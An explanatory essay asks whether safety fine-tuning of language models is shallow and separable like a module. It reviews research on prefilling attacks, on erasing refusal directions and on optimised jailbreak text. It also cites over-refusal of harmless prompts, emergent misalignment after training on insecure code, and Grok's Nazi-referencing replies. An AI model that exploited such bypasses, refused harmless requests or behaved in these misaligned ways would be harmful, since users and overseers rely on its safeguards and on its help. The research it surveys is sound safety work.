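# Shallow safety alignment as evidence that fine-tuning already behaves like a thin module

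## Safety fine-tuning and the claim that it adds only a thin module

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies that offer these models as assistants also train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon, and this training is called safety fine-tuning. Several research groups have found that it changes a model surprisingly little. This could suggest that safety fine-tuning already works like a small module attached to an otherwise unchanged model, and that developers might as well build it as a real module. Whether that follows depends on what the training changes and where.

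### How an assistant is trained

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, store what it has learned.

In *Large Language Models*, Türkoğlu (2026) divides training into pretraining and post-training. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, and the result is called the base model. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published every step of one such pipeline in *Olmo 3*, whose pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text, including web pages, academic papers and code. A base model has learned a great deal but only continues documents. Given a question, it may answer or add three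 more questions, because some documents continue that way.

Post-training covers everything after that. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers to example requests. Preference training comes next, in one of two common forms. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank answers, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and its scores are used to train the assistant further. Direct preference optimization (DPO) omits the second model and trains the assistant directly on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. *Tulu 3* (2024) traces this order of steps to InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and notes that later recipes use several rounds of training and a mixture of algorithms. Many now end with another stage of reinforcement learning, in which a program checks whether an answer to, say, a mathematics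 problem is correct.

Refusal training has no stage of its own. It rides along in the others. In the simplest version developers collect harmful requests, pair each with a refusal, and mix these pairs with ordinary material. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives the quantity that training tries to make small as a weighted sum:

total loss = α × (loss on refusing harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (loss on answering harmless ones)

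The weight α lies between 0 and 1. A larger α puts more emphasis on safety and may reduce utility, meaning performance on ordinary, harmless tasks. Under DPO, the refusal serves as the preferred answer. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) uses refusals written by the model itself for this purpose, rather than a curated collection of human-written ones.

Safety fine-tuning can easily make a model refuse harmless requests. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, fine-tuned the base model Llama-3.1-8B on 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. On a set of harmless prompts that merely sound alarming, its refusal rate rose from 6% to about 60%. One remedy, from Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) in *How I Aligned Your Model*, is to replace only the dangerous phrases in a harmful request with innocent ones and train on both versions, so that the model has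 to judge a request by its content rather than its tone.

Fine-tuning takes little computation compared with pretraining. For the largest InstructGPT model, Türkoğlu cites 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation) for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for reinforcement learning, together less than 2% of the 3,640 for pretraining the underlying GPT-3. The share has grown since. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 47 days of pretraining and 9 of post-training, and its developers then ran the reinforcement learning for another 21 days, on fewer chips, to produce an improved version. Safety is a small part of that work. In the supervised fine-tuning data for the smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model, roughly 90,000 of 2.27 million prompts (about 4%) concern safety, while some 669,000 concern coding.

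Figures like these measure the effort put into safety fine-tuning, not its effect, so they don't show that it changes little. The 20,000 prompts in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment are a trivial amount of data, but they raised the rate of mistaken refusals tenfold.

### Measuring how much a model has changed

To compare a model before and after fine-tuning, researchers can look at its outputs, at its internal states or at its weights.

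For outputs the usual yardstick is KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which measures how far one probability distribution differs from another. For each possible next token, take the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, then average these logarithms, weighting each by the first model's probability for that token:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(token) × log [ P(token) / Q(token) ]

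Suppose a base model begins its reply to a harmful request with "Sure" 90% of the time and with "I", as in "I cannot", 10% of the time, and fine-tuning reverses these probabilities. The KL divergence at this position is then about 1.76, using natural logarithms. It would be zero if fine-tuning had left the probabilities unchanged. Because KL divergence can be measured at each token position, it can show where in a reply two models differ. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) used it this way in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* and found the difference concentrated in the first few tokens, a pattern they named shallow safety alignment.

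A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers for every token, often several thousand long, and turns it into a new list. These lists are called activations. A list of 4,000 numbers is also a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, and some directions in that space are associated with recognisable behaviour. To find one, researchers average the activations for harmful prompts and for harmless prompts, then subtract one average from the other. If pushing the activations along the resulting direction changes whether the model refuses, they call it a refusal direction.

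A layer's weights are arranged in matrices, rectangular tables of numbers that multiply the activations. Fine-tuning changes a matrix W into W + ΔW. One measure of how complicated the change is is the rank of ΔW, the number of independent directions in which it can shift the layer's output. A rank-one change can shift the output only along a single line, whatever the input. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the rank can be as high as 4,096.

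Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, fixes the rank in advance. The original matrix stays frozen, and training adjusts only two narrow matrices, B and A, whose product is the change:

ΔW = B × A

At rank 8, adapting a matrix of that size requires training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or about 0.4% as many. Developers can save the result, a LoRA adapter, as a separate file and load or remove it at will. Although this makes the adapter look like a module, its effects may not be separate from the rest of the model, because once loaded it adds its output to the same activations that the model uses for everything else.

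### Changing refusals without changing the code

Suppose a company's assistant writes good code, but security customers complain that it refuses legitimate work, such as testing their own systems for holes. The company wants it to refuse these customers less often without changing its coding ability.

Under monolithic fine-tuning, a developer trains the model further, and any of the weights may change because none are reserved for alignment. Since all abilities share these weights, almost any added data can disturb one of them, so the developer has to rerun the coding tests to know whether coding ability survived. An experiment by Ettinger and colleagues shows why this is necessary. They started with a base mixture of 100,000 training examples and separately tested the effect of adding different kinds of data. Adding safety data lowered the score on one coding test from 35.4 to 31.7, even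 though the average over all tests rose from 39.2 to 40.9. The drop is probably not specific to safety data, because multilingual data lowered the same coding score to 30.5 and chat data lowered it to 28.7.

OpenAI faced this problem in May 2026, when it gave selected defenders of critical infrastructure a variant of its GPT-5.5 model. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the variant as "primarily trained to be more permissive on security-related tasks" and not intended to add significant capability. The company also warned customers not to expect the variant to beat the ordinary GPT-5.5 on every security evaluation. Demand for such models persisted. When OpenAI released a successor in August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the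 leading models.

A modular design puts alignment into a separately trained component with a known boundary, so the company in the example would adjust or replace only that component. Anthropic did something close to this in June 2026, when it released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, uses classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and pass them to an older model. Claude Mythos 5, for vetted defenders, is the same model without the cybersecurity safeguards. The classifiers intervene in fewer than 5% of sessions, sometimes on harmless requests, and in the remaining sessions the two versions perform effectively the same.

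Even here, the classifiers address only misuse by users, which is one part of what people mean by alignment. The model's honesty, and its behaviour when nobody has asked for anything dangerous, depend on the shared weights, so Anthropic expected both versions to score about the same in its tests for misaligned behaviour. Companies can use more than one method. OpenAI also relaxes the separate classifiers around the ordinary GPT-5.5 for users it has vetted. Other designs put the module inside the model, as an adapter or a set of extra layers.

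### The argument in four premises

The case for treating fine-tuning as a module that developers have so far built carelessly runs as follows.

1. Safety fine-tuning changes little in the base model.
2. A change that small is in effect an add-on.
3. The add-on is badly separated from the rest of the model.
4. Building it as a proper module therefore loses nothing and gains order.

Providers with many kinds of customers have reason to like the conclusion that safety fine-tuning adds only a thin module. In *PALETTE*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) object that current models apply a single refusal policy to everyone, so a vaccine researcher gets the same refusal as a stranger with bad intentions. They want providers to keep a small safety adapter for each sensitive field and load the ones that a verified user's authorization covers. These adapters would also be easier to audit than a separate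 retrained model for every kind of customer. If fine-tuning is already a thin add-on, switching to such adapters seems like a minor reorganization.

Some researchers resist the idea of a thin module because they regard thinness as the defect. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, warn that safety training confined to post-training "may remain shallow and fragile". They inserted short safety judgments into the pretraining text of models with 1.7 billion parameters (small by commercial standards), which substantially reduced the success of attacks, including those that fine-tune the model. Qi and colleagues, whose measurements are among the best evidence for premise 1, similarly conclude that developers should make alignment reach deeper into the reply. Someone who agrees with these researchers can accept that safety fine-tuning is thin today and still think that a detachable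 module would make that weakness permanent.

Whether premise 1 is true is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on what is measured. A change could affect only a few token positions and still involve weights in every layer.

The second premise is the most vulnerable part of the argument. A change can be small without being removable without damage. A programmer who edits one line in a library that a hundred programs share has made a tiny change, but nobody would call it an add-on, because it isn't a separate part that can be taken out again. Premise 3 also seems to contradict premise 2, since a badly separated add-on is hardly an add-on. The two are consistent only if "add-on" is read weakly, as a late and minor layer of behaviour that leaves the older abilities in place, whether or not anyone can remove it cleanly. Premise 2 is plausible on that reading, but it gives much less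 support to the hope of swapping safety components in and out.

Published evidence on premise 3 is mixed, partly because "separated" has more than one meaning. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) found that fine-tuning all the weights on safety data can badly damage general performance, whereas a LoRA adapter trained only on refusals did almost no harm. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025) argues that ordinary LoRA safety tuning entangles safety with the base model's computations, so operators cannot adjust the strength of the alignment without running an aligned and an unaligned model side by side. These findings can both be true, because the first concerns whether other skills survive the training and the second concerns whether anyone can adjust the safety behaviour afterwards. Nguyen and colleagues looked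 for both properties at once, together with refusals that do not depend on a few fragile components, and none of the three training methods they compared achieved all of these.

"Loses nothing" in premise 4 is a strong claim. If the owner can remove a component, a thief or a careless customer might remove it too, which is presumably why the scheme of Tan and colleagues keeps the adapters on the provider's servers and gives users access only to the model's answers. Developers who publish their weights have no such protection. Alignment may also work better when it is mixed in with the rest of what the model has learned, in which case a separate module would be tidier but less safe.

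The premises can fail independently, so each needs its own test. Before testing the second, researchers need to define "small" and "separable" without using either term to define the other.

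## What would make fine-tuning a module: being small and being separable

A change to a model is small or large by some measure, such as the number of weights it alters. Whether it is separable depends on what people can do with it, such as removing it without damaging the rest of the model. A change can have either property without the other.

### Four measures of thinness

Researchers who call safety fine-tuning shallow or low-dimensional have measured it in different ways. "Thin" can mean any of the following:

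- The change affects few token positions, judged by KL divergence.
- It acts along few directions in the model's activations, perhaps only one.
- The change to each weight matrix has low rank.
- It takes few bits to store, for someone who already has the original model.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on school mathematics problems, adjusting only 13 numbers of 16 bits each, or 26 bytes in total. The model's score rose from 76% to 91%. (Elsewhere the paper lists the untrained model at 88%, a figure from earlier work, which would make the gain much smaller.) With supervised fine-tuning, adjusting 13 numbers raised the score to only 83%. They suspect this is because a model imitating an example has to absorb all its details, relevant or not, whereas a reward carries very little information,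 nearly all of it relevant.

The measures often disagree. In that experiment, fixed random matrices turn the 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, into changes to weight matrices throughout the model. An ordinary LoRA adapter for Llama-3-8B has at least 3 million trained numbers even at rank one, the lowest possible, because it stores two long vectors for every matrix it adapts. That is more than 200,000 times as many trained numbers as in the experiment.

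Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found a similar conflict in published models. They compared the weights before and after reinforcement learning or preference training, including DPO. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed the same, to within a small tolerance, although training was free to change all of them. That is thin if we count changed weights, but in the four models whose ranks they report, the changes had over 99% of the maximum rank and were scattered through almost every matrix. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged.

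A change to so few weights can still have almost full rank. For example, adding 0.01 to each diagonal entry of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix alters only 0.02% of the entries and can be described in one sentence, but the change has rank 4,096, whereas adding 0.01 to all 16.8 million entries is a change of rank one.

We can't infer the rank of a fine-tuning update from the token positions it affects, because a rank-one update could change every word of a reply, for instance by making it more formal. So evidence that safety fine-tuning is thin by one measure doesn't show that it is thin by another.

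### Simon's nearly decomposable systems

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) asked why scientists can so often study one part of a complex system and ignore the rest. He answered that many systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that the interactions among their subsystems are "weak, but not negligible". Levin observes in *The Architect of Complexity* that Simon ties this idea to modularity, and it works well as a definition of a module.

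Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and the partitions that divide each room into cubicles insulate poorly. If the cubicles start at very different temperatures, those in the same room will be about equally warm after several hours, but large differences between rooms may remain. After several days, the whole building will be at nearly the same temperature.

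We can arrange the rates of heat flow between cubicles in a matrix, with cubicles from the same room next to each other. The large numbers then form square blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is at most some small value ε. Each room behaves almost independently in the short run and depends on the other rooms only in aggregate in the long run, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the long-run changes.

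Being a module is a matter of degree, because how small ε has to be depends on how good an approximation the analyst wants. The size of the subsystem doesn't matter under this definition. A cupboard and a hall that fills half the building are equally good subsystems if their walls insulate equally well.

Language models may not fit Simon's idea of near-decomposability, in which subsystems are only weakly linked. Simon noted that consumption in an economy is an exception because it has strong links to most other subsystems. Safety could be similar, since judging whether a request is dangerous may draw on whatever the model knows about chemistry, law or computer security. *Simon on complexity* (2013), a commentary, also calls non-linearity a problem for near-decomposability. In a non-linear system such as a neural network, a weak interaction can have a large effect. Researchers therefore have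 to check both whether the links between a safety component and the rest of the model are weak and how those links affect the model's behaviour.

### Four tests of separability

People want to do four things with a safety module, and each gives a test.

- Removal: someone can take the component out, and the model's other abilities stay as they were.
- Protection: later training on other material does not change what the component does.
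- Transfer: the component still works when someone puts it into another model.
- Independent adjustment: an operator can make the component stronger or weaker, and only the behaviour it is meant to govern changes.

The useful test of separability is whether someone can remove a model's refusals and keep the rest of what post-training taught it, such as following instructions. Anyone who kept the base model's weights can restore them, whatever the training did, but this loses the instruction-following along with the refusals.

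Being able to switch a component on and off is also not enough to make it a module. *Tina* (2025), which describes small reasoning models trained with LoRA, credits the method with "modularity" for this reason, but users can switch any adapter on and off, including one that does serious damage while it is loaded.

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, turned part of this into an equation. Let θ₀ be the original weights and τᵢ the change that results from fine-tuning on task i. Someone adds several of these changes at once, each multiplied by a strength αᵢ. The model f is "weight disentangled" if its output for any input x satisfies

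f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ + …) = f(x; θ₀ + αᵢτᵢ) if x belongs to task i

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ + …) = f(x; θ₀) if x belongs to none of the tasks

The equation means that each change affects the output only for its own inputs. Setting αᵢ to zero removes a change, and varying αᵢ adjusts it independently of the others. The equation doesn't cover transferring a change to another model, or later training that starts from already changed weights.

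They tested this on CLIP models, which match images with text. If a model is disentangled, subtracting a task's change from the original weights should make it worse only at that task. In the largest model, average accuracy on eight target tasks fell from 64.4% to 18.0%, while accuracy on a control task fell only from 75.5% to 72.5%. They had limited the strength of the subtraction to keep the drop on the control task small. In a smaller model, interference between tasks grew once the strengths rose above 1, so an operator could adjust the tasks independently only within a limited range.

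### A worked example

A model whose activations consist of just two numbers is enough to show how thin and separable come apart. Let b = (1, 0) be a harmless input and h = (0, 1) a harmful one. Fine-tuning adds a rank-one change to a weight matrix:

ΔW = u vᵀ

For an input x, this shifts the output by u × (v · x), where v · x means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The vector u is the direction of the shift, for example towards refusing, and v determines which inputs cause it.

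| Choice of v | Rank | Shift for harmless b | Shift for harmful h |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | u |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0.6u | 0.8u |

Both changes have rank one and a v of length 1, so they are equally thin, but only the one with v = (0, 1) is separable. With v = (0.6, 0.8), the harmless input moves three-quarters as far towards refusal as the harmful one. Turning down the strength doesn't make this change separable, because both shifts shrink by the same factor, to 0.3u and 0.4u at half strength.

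A change can also be separable without being thin. Suppose the activations have 200 entries, and harmless inputs use only the first 100 while harmful inputs use only the last 100. A change that acts only on the last 100 leaves the output for every harmless input exactly the same, but it can have rank 100 and contain 20,000 freely chosen numbers, compared with 400 for a rank-one change.

Even v = (0, 1) can fail the transfer test. If a second model represents harmful inputs as (1, 0) and harmless ones as (0, 1), copying the change into it pushes the harmless inputs towards refusal and does nothing to the harmful ones. Transfer works only if both models use roughly the same directions to represent the same things, which may be true of models with a common origin. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, took a direction associated with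 general misbehaviour from one model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. About 2.8% of the second model's answers were then misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions.

Training on the harmless input b disturbs the refusals only to the extent that b overlaps with the harmful input h. A training step on b changes the weights by g bᵀ, for some vector g, so it shifts the output for h by g × (b · h). Because b · h is zero, harmless training cannot disturb the refusals. If h were (0.6, 0.8) instead, each step would shift the output for h by 0.6 times as much as the output for b.

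Real inputs probably overlap a good deal. *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (2024) pairs a question about how to dispose of evidence after a crime with one about how to dispose of recyclable materials, and a model presumably processes both with many of the same internal features. In *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) proved that if weight changes are small enough for a linear approximation to hold, the changes for two tasks do not interfere when the tasks rely on entirely different features. They concede that this last condition rarely holds in practice.

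Low rank may even make a change harder to contain. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security holes, then asked it questions unrelated to code. With a rank-32 adapter, 3.4% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning on the same data. They argue that a small adapter lacks the capacity to learn the narrow habit by itself, so training draws on a general "bad character" that the model already represents, while full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn only the habit. The rates are low, and the result comes mainly from one model. It also depends on the data, since full fine-tuning on bad medical advice produced broad misbehaviour in about a fifth of answers. And *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* found that a low-rank refusal adapter barely harmed other skills. Knowing that a change has low rank is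 therefore not enough to predict how far its effects will spread.

### Three hard cases

A system prompt, which is text that an operator places ahead of every conversation, alters no weights and takes up very few bits. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted replies with Nazi references, some of them unprompted, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior' and blames 'MechaHitler' on a bad update* (2025). In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, xAI traced the behaviour to three passages of instructions, totalling about 300 characters, one of which told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct".

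A system prompt passes the removal test because it is easy to delete. Later training can't alter its text, though it can alter how the model responds to it, and the same words may have a different effect in another model. Adjustment is harder than removal. *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* proposed that a safety prompt might work either by helping the model recognise harmful requests or by making it more likely to refuse requests it already recognises as harmful. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports that prompts change how readily a model refuses more than they change its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. An operator who uses a prompt to get more refusals should therefore expect more refusals of harmless requests too.

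An external filter, such as the classifiers around Claude Fable 5, may itself be a language model with billions of weights, so it isn't necessarily thin. But it easily passes all four tests because it shares no weights with the model it guards. A filter can be separable and still work badly, since separability concerns only how a component connects to the rest of the system. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, point out that the value of one such filter, Llama Guard, depends on its list of forbidden categories and on how often it misclassifies.

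The last case is a flaw that Apple fixed in 2014 in its software for setting up secure internet connections. According to ACM Queue, the cause was one duplicated line, a "goto" statement that makes the program jump to another point. The extra jump cut the setup procedure short and left users open to interception. Measured in bits, this is about as small as a change can be, and anyone who knew about the line could delete it without harm. It still isn't a module, because it has no function of its own that an operator could strengthen, weaken or move to another program, and its effect comes entirely from the code around it. Passing the removal test alone is therefore weak evidence that something is a module.

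### The off-switch fallacy

The Apple flaw also shows that a mechanism need not be small just because a way to disable it is easy to find. One stray line disabled a security procedure that was longer than one line.

The same thing can happen in the 200-entry model above. Suppose its rank-100 change takes effect only when one particular activation, which responds to any harmful input, is above zero. Forcing that activation to zero would then disable the whole change. It would be wrong to conclude that refusal in this model is one-dimensional, because only the switch is one-dimensional, and the change it controls involves 20,000 numbers.

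Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, showed how misleading such experiments can be by trying them on a chip whose design engineers fully understand. They simulated the processor of an early games console and disabled its transistors one at a time to see whether three games would still start. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any one of another 1,565 made no difference. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, so a naive experimenter might claim to have found a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording call such a finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as addition, that a particular game happens to need.

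The psychologist Richard Gregory, in an interview for Web of Stories, made a related point about damaged brains. A radio may howl after someone takes out a part, but that doesn't mean the part was there to suppress howling, because removing it changes the conditions under which all the remaining parts work. Similarly, if a model stops refusing after researchers erase one direction from its activations, they have learned that refusal depends on that direction, but not that it consists only of that direction.

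In their survey, Ulurmak and Kurban apply this caution to safety training. They accept that researchers have found localised components that control refusal in particular models, and that this supports the idea that some refusal behaviour is modular. But they say this evidence "does not show that safety as a whole is merely an appended filter". They also think the existing studies cover too few models and interventions to justify a general division of alignment into "deep" and "shallow". This seems right, in part because refusal is only one of the things safety training is supposed to teach.

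One version of the thin-module claim survives the fallacy, however, because fine-tuning may have added only the switch. If the base model had already learned from its pretraining text to recognise dangerous requests, the machinery behind a sensible refusal could be large even though fine-tuning contributed little of it, much as a wrapper can hide or redirect an ability without altering it. Finding an off switch in the finished model doesn't show which parts existed before fine-tuning, so researchers have to compare the finished model with the base model.

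## Changes in the output: the first few tokens

In a 2024 paper, published the next year at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Qi and colleagues compared two base models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, with the assistants that Meta and Google built from them. Most later work on shallow safety alignment starts from their results, including work that disputes their remedy.

### Base models can already finish a refusal

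The test consisted of 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of misuse. GPT-4 graded every reply from 1 to 5, and only replies with the worst grade counted as harmful. The assistants refused almost every time, usually with the same few opening words. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and the Gemma assistant began with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

Qi and colleagues then began the base models' replies with openings like these and let the models continue. The table gives the share of harmful replies.

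| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With the best opening, the base models produced harmful replies about as rarely as the assistants did without one, which was 0% of the time for Llama and 2.1% for Gemma. This makes sense because people who write "I apologize, but I cannot" seldom go on to do what they have just refused to do, and base models learn this pattern from their pretraining text.

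So pretraining already teaches a model almost everything it needs to write the rest of a refusal once it has the opening, but safety fine-tuning still has to teach it when to start one. This experiment doesn't measure how much fine-tuning that takes, because the researchers chose the opening themselves and supplied it only for harmful requests. A base model given the same opening after a request for a soup recipe would presumably decline to give the recipe.

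### Measuring the change at each position

Qi and colleagues measured where in a reply each assistant differs from its base model. They used harmful answers to the same 330 instructions, generated by a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. At each position in an answer, they computed the KL divergence between the assistant's next-token prediction and the base model's. For both pairs of models, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later on.

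A made-up example gives a sense of the sizes involved. Suppose the base model begins its reply with a refusal word with probability 0.05 and the assistant does so with probability 0.95. Treating all other words as a single alternative, the divergence is

0.95 × ln(0.95 / 0.05) + 0.05 × ln(0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 2.65

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Further into the refusal, fine-tuning might raise the probability of the next word from 0.90 to 0.92:

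0.92 × ln(0.92 / 0.90) + 0.08 × ln(0.08 / 0.10) ≈ 0.002

The first change is more than a thousand times as large as the second. The paper quotes a refusal that is 325 tokens long. If each of the other 324 tokens changed by the smaller amount, they would add about 0.77 nats in total, less than a third of what the first token contributes.

A model whose fine-tuning mainly changed the first few tokens of its answers can look safer than it is. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before, so training can make a harmful answer practically impossible by driving only the first token's probability close to zero. The probabilities of the later tokens, given the ones before them, may stay as they were in the base model. Ordinary tests would not reveal this, because the assistant never starts the harmful answer. But when Qi and colleagues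 had the assistants continue from the beginning of a harmful answer, the share of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50% as that beginning got longer.

These models are old, but newer ones behave similarly. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found in *Any-Depth Alignment* that refusal rates fell from nearly 100% to below 10% once the response contained 25 tokens of a harmful answer, even for recent models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly but was less than 25% at 100 tokens.

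Part of the early divergence between an assistant and its base model may come from learning to chat rather than learning to refuse, because the two models differ by all of post-training. Other researchers have found a similar early concentration in general instruction tuning. KL divergence also measures only the size of a change, so a large value at some position doesn't show that the model became safer there. The experiment with supplied openings is better evidence about safety because it measures harmful replies.

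### Why training stops there

Qi and colleagues blamed the training data, which doesn't give the model practice at stopping partway through a harmful answer. People who write example refusals don't begin with half a harmful answer and then switch to refusing. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own replies, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful beginning to penalize.

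This explains why the model learns so little about harmful answers in progress, but training examples do contain complete refusals, hundreds of tokens long. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked why the later tokens of those refusals have so little effect. They attribute this to autoregressive consistency, the tendency of a model that predicts each token from the previous ones to continue in the direction the text has already taken. Once the reply says "I cannot", the base model already predicts the rest of the refusal well, so it has little left to learn from those tokens.

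The mathematics begins with how a model turns scores into probabilities. For every possible next token it computes a score, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If a token has probability p, then raising its score slightly raises p at the rate

p(1 − p)

This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so changing the weights barely changes the probability of a token that is already nearly certain.

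A token's probability p changes with its score at a rate of p(1 − p), which is as low when p is 0.01 as when it is 0.99. But training minimises −log p, and taking the logarithm divides this rate by p, so training pushes the token's score up with a strength of 1 − p. That strength is 0.95 for the first word of a refusal if the word has probability 0.05, but only 0.01 for a later word that already has probability 0.99.

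Lyu and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They assume that for any small number ε there is some position in the reply after which the base model gives the actual next token a probability above 1 − ε, whether the reply is a refusal or a harmful answer. From this they prove that, beyond that position, the sensitivity of the predicted probabilities to the weights is below

C × √(2ε)

where C is a cap on how fast the scores respond to the weights. They then show by induction that the suppression persists over K steps of supervised fine-tuning or DPO, so that the late predictions end up within a chosen distance ε₂ of the base model's. The step size η has to satisfy

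η ≤ (√(ε + ε₂) − √ε) / (αKG)

where G is a cap on the size of the gradient (the slope that training follows) and α is a constant that depends on how smoothly the model's predictions vary with its weights. Each step moves the weights by at most ηG, so this condition limits the total distance they can travel. The theorem is about moderate fine-tuning and doesn't rule out that very long or aggressive training would reach the later tokens.

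The theorem's main assumption is also idealised. When Lyu and colleagues measured Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on refusals and harmful answers, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5 rather than close to 1. With ε = 0.5 the bound equals C, which means no suppression. They argue that 0.5 is high for ordinary language, where many continuations mean the same thing, and claim only that their measurements support a softer version of the assumption. The theorem is probably best read as an idealised description of a mechanism that holds less strictly in real models.

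The mechanism may not require the base model to be nearly certain of the next word. Suppose that after "I cannot", both the base model and the refusals in the training data continue with "help" half the time and "assist" half the time. Each example pushes the model towards its own word, but the pushes cancel on average, so training leaves the model's predictions at this position unchanged. The base model only has to continue refusals roughly as the training examples do, and the experiment with supplied openings suggests that it already does.

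### A rival explanation

In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (AAAI 2026), Bach, Nguyen and colleagues also trace the pattern to gradients that are strong at early tokens and weak at later ones, but they attribute this to position itself. Later tokens depend on a longer context, which in their view dilutes the training signal. Early tokens also influence every prediction that follows, so the weights behind them receive corrections from many positions at once. They argue for both effects in words, without a theorem.

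On Llama 3.1 8B, they measured a KL divergence of about 1.8 at the start of the reply and about 0.5 some 20 tokens later. To locate the parts that training left unfinished, they counted "base-favored tokens", which are tokens that are more probable under the base model than under the assistant. At early positions, they found about 45 for harmful requests and 30 for harmless ones. At later positions, they found 35 and 25. Most were line breaks, punctuation and other formatting, not harmful words.

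This count is hard to interpret. Each model's token probabilities add up to one, so if two models disagree at all, each must give some tokens a higher probability than the other does. The count was highest at the start of the reply, where training had changed the output the most. The comparison also paired the base version of Llama 3.1 with the assistant version of Llama 3, so some of the disagreement may not come from safety training.

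In a second, more informative experiment in the same paper, Bach and colleagues lowered the score of each token that the base model favored more than the post-trained model did, in proportion to the gap between the two. Doing this while the assistant was writing exaggerated whatever post-training had changed. When the reply already contained four tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful continuations fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. Most ability scores moved by a point or two, although one test of recognising toxic language dropped from 53.3% to 48.6%. So post-training had also changed the later positions in a useful direction, but too weakly to stop the reply on its own. "A few tokens deep" therefore describes only where the change is large enough to decide the outcome.

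The two explanations differ on how well the model should learn a surprising token late in a reply. It should learn the token poorly if distance from the start weakens the signal, but easily if predictability does, since the token's probability p is low and 1 − p is close to one. Qi and colleagues had already run roughly this kind of experiment.

### Teaching a model to recover

Qi and colleagues built "safety recovery examples", each consisting of a harmful request, the beginning of a harmful answer and then an abrupt refusal. People would rarely write such text unprompted, because the answer seems to break off mid-sentence. They used 256 harmful requests, with the refusal coming immediately half the time and after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer otherwise. They also mixed in ordinary requests, with answers from the original model, to preserve its other behaviour.

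This training made Llama-2-7B-Chat much better at stopping a harmful answer that had already begun. Harmful replies fell from 42.1% to 2.8% when the reply started with five tokens of a harmful answer, and from 57.0% to 4.5% when it started with 40. The KL divergence from the base model also rose at later token positions. The improvement was smaller against text that an algorithm had optimised to defeat refusals, where harmful replies fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on the same 330 instructions. General ability hardly changed: the model's win rate in a comparison of everyday answers went from 51.8% to 49.5%, and its mathematics and coding scores stayed within half a point.

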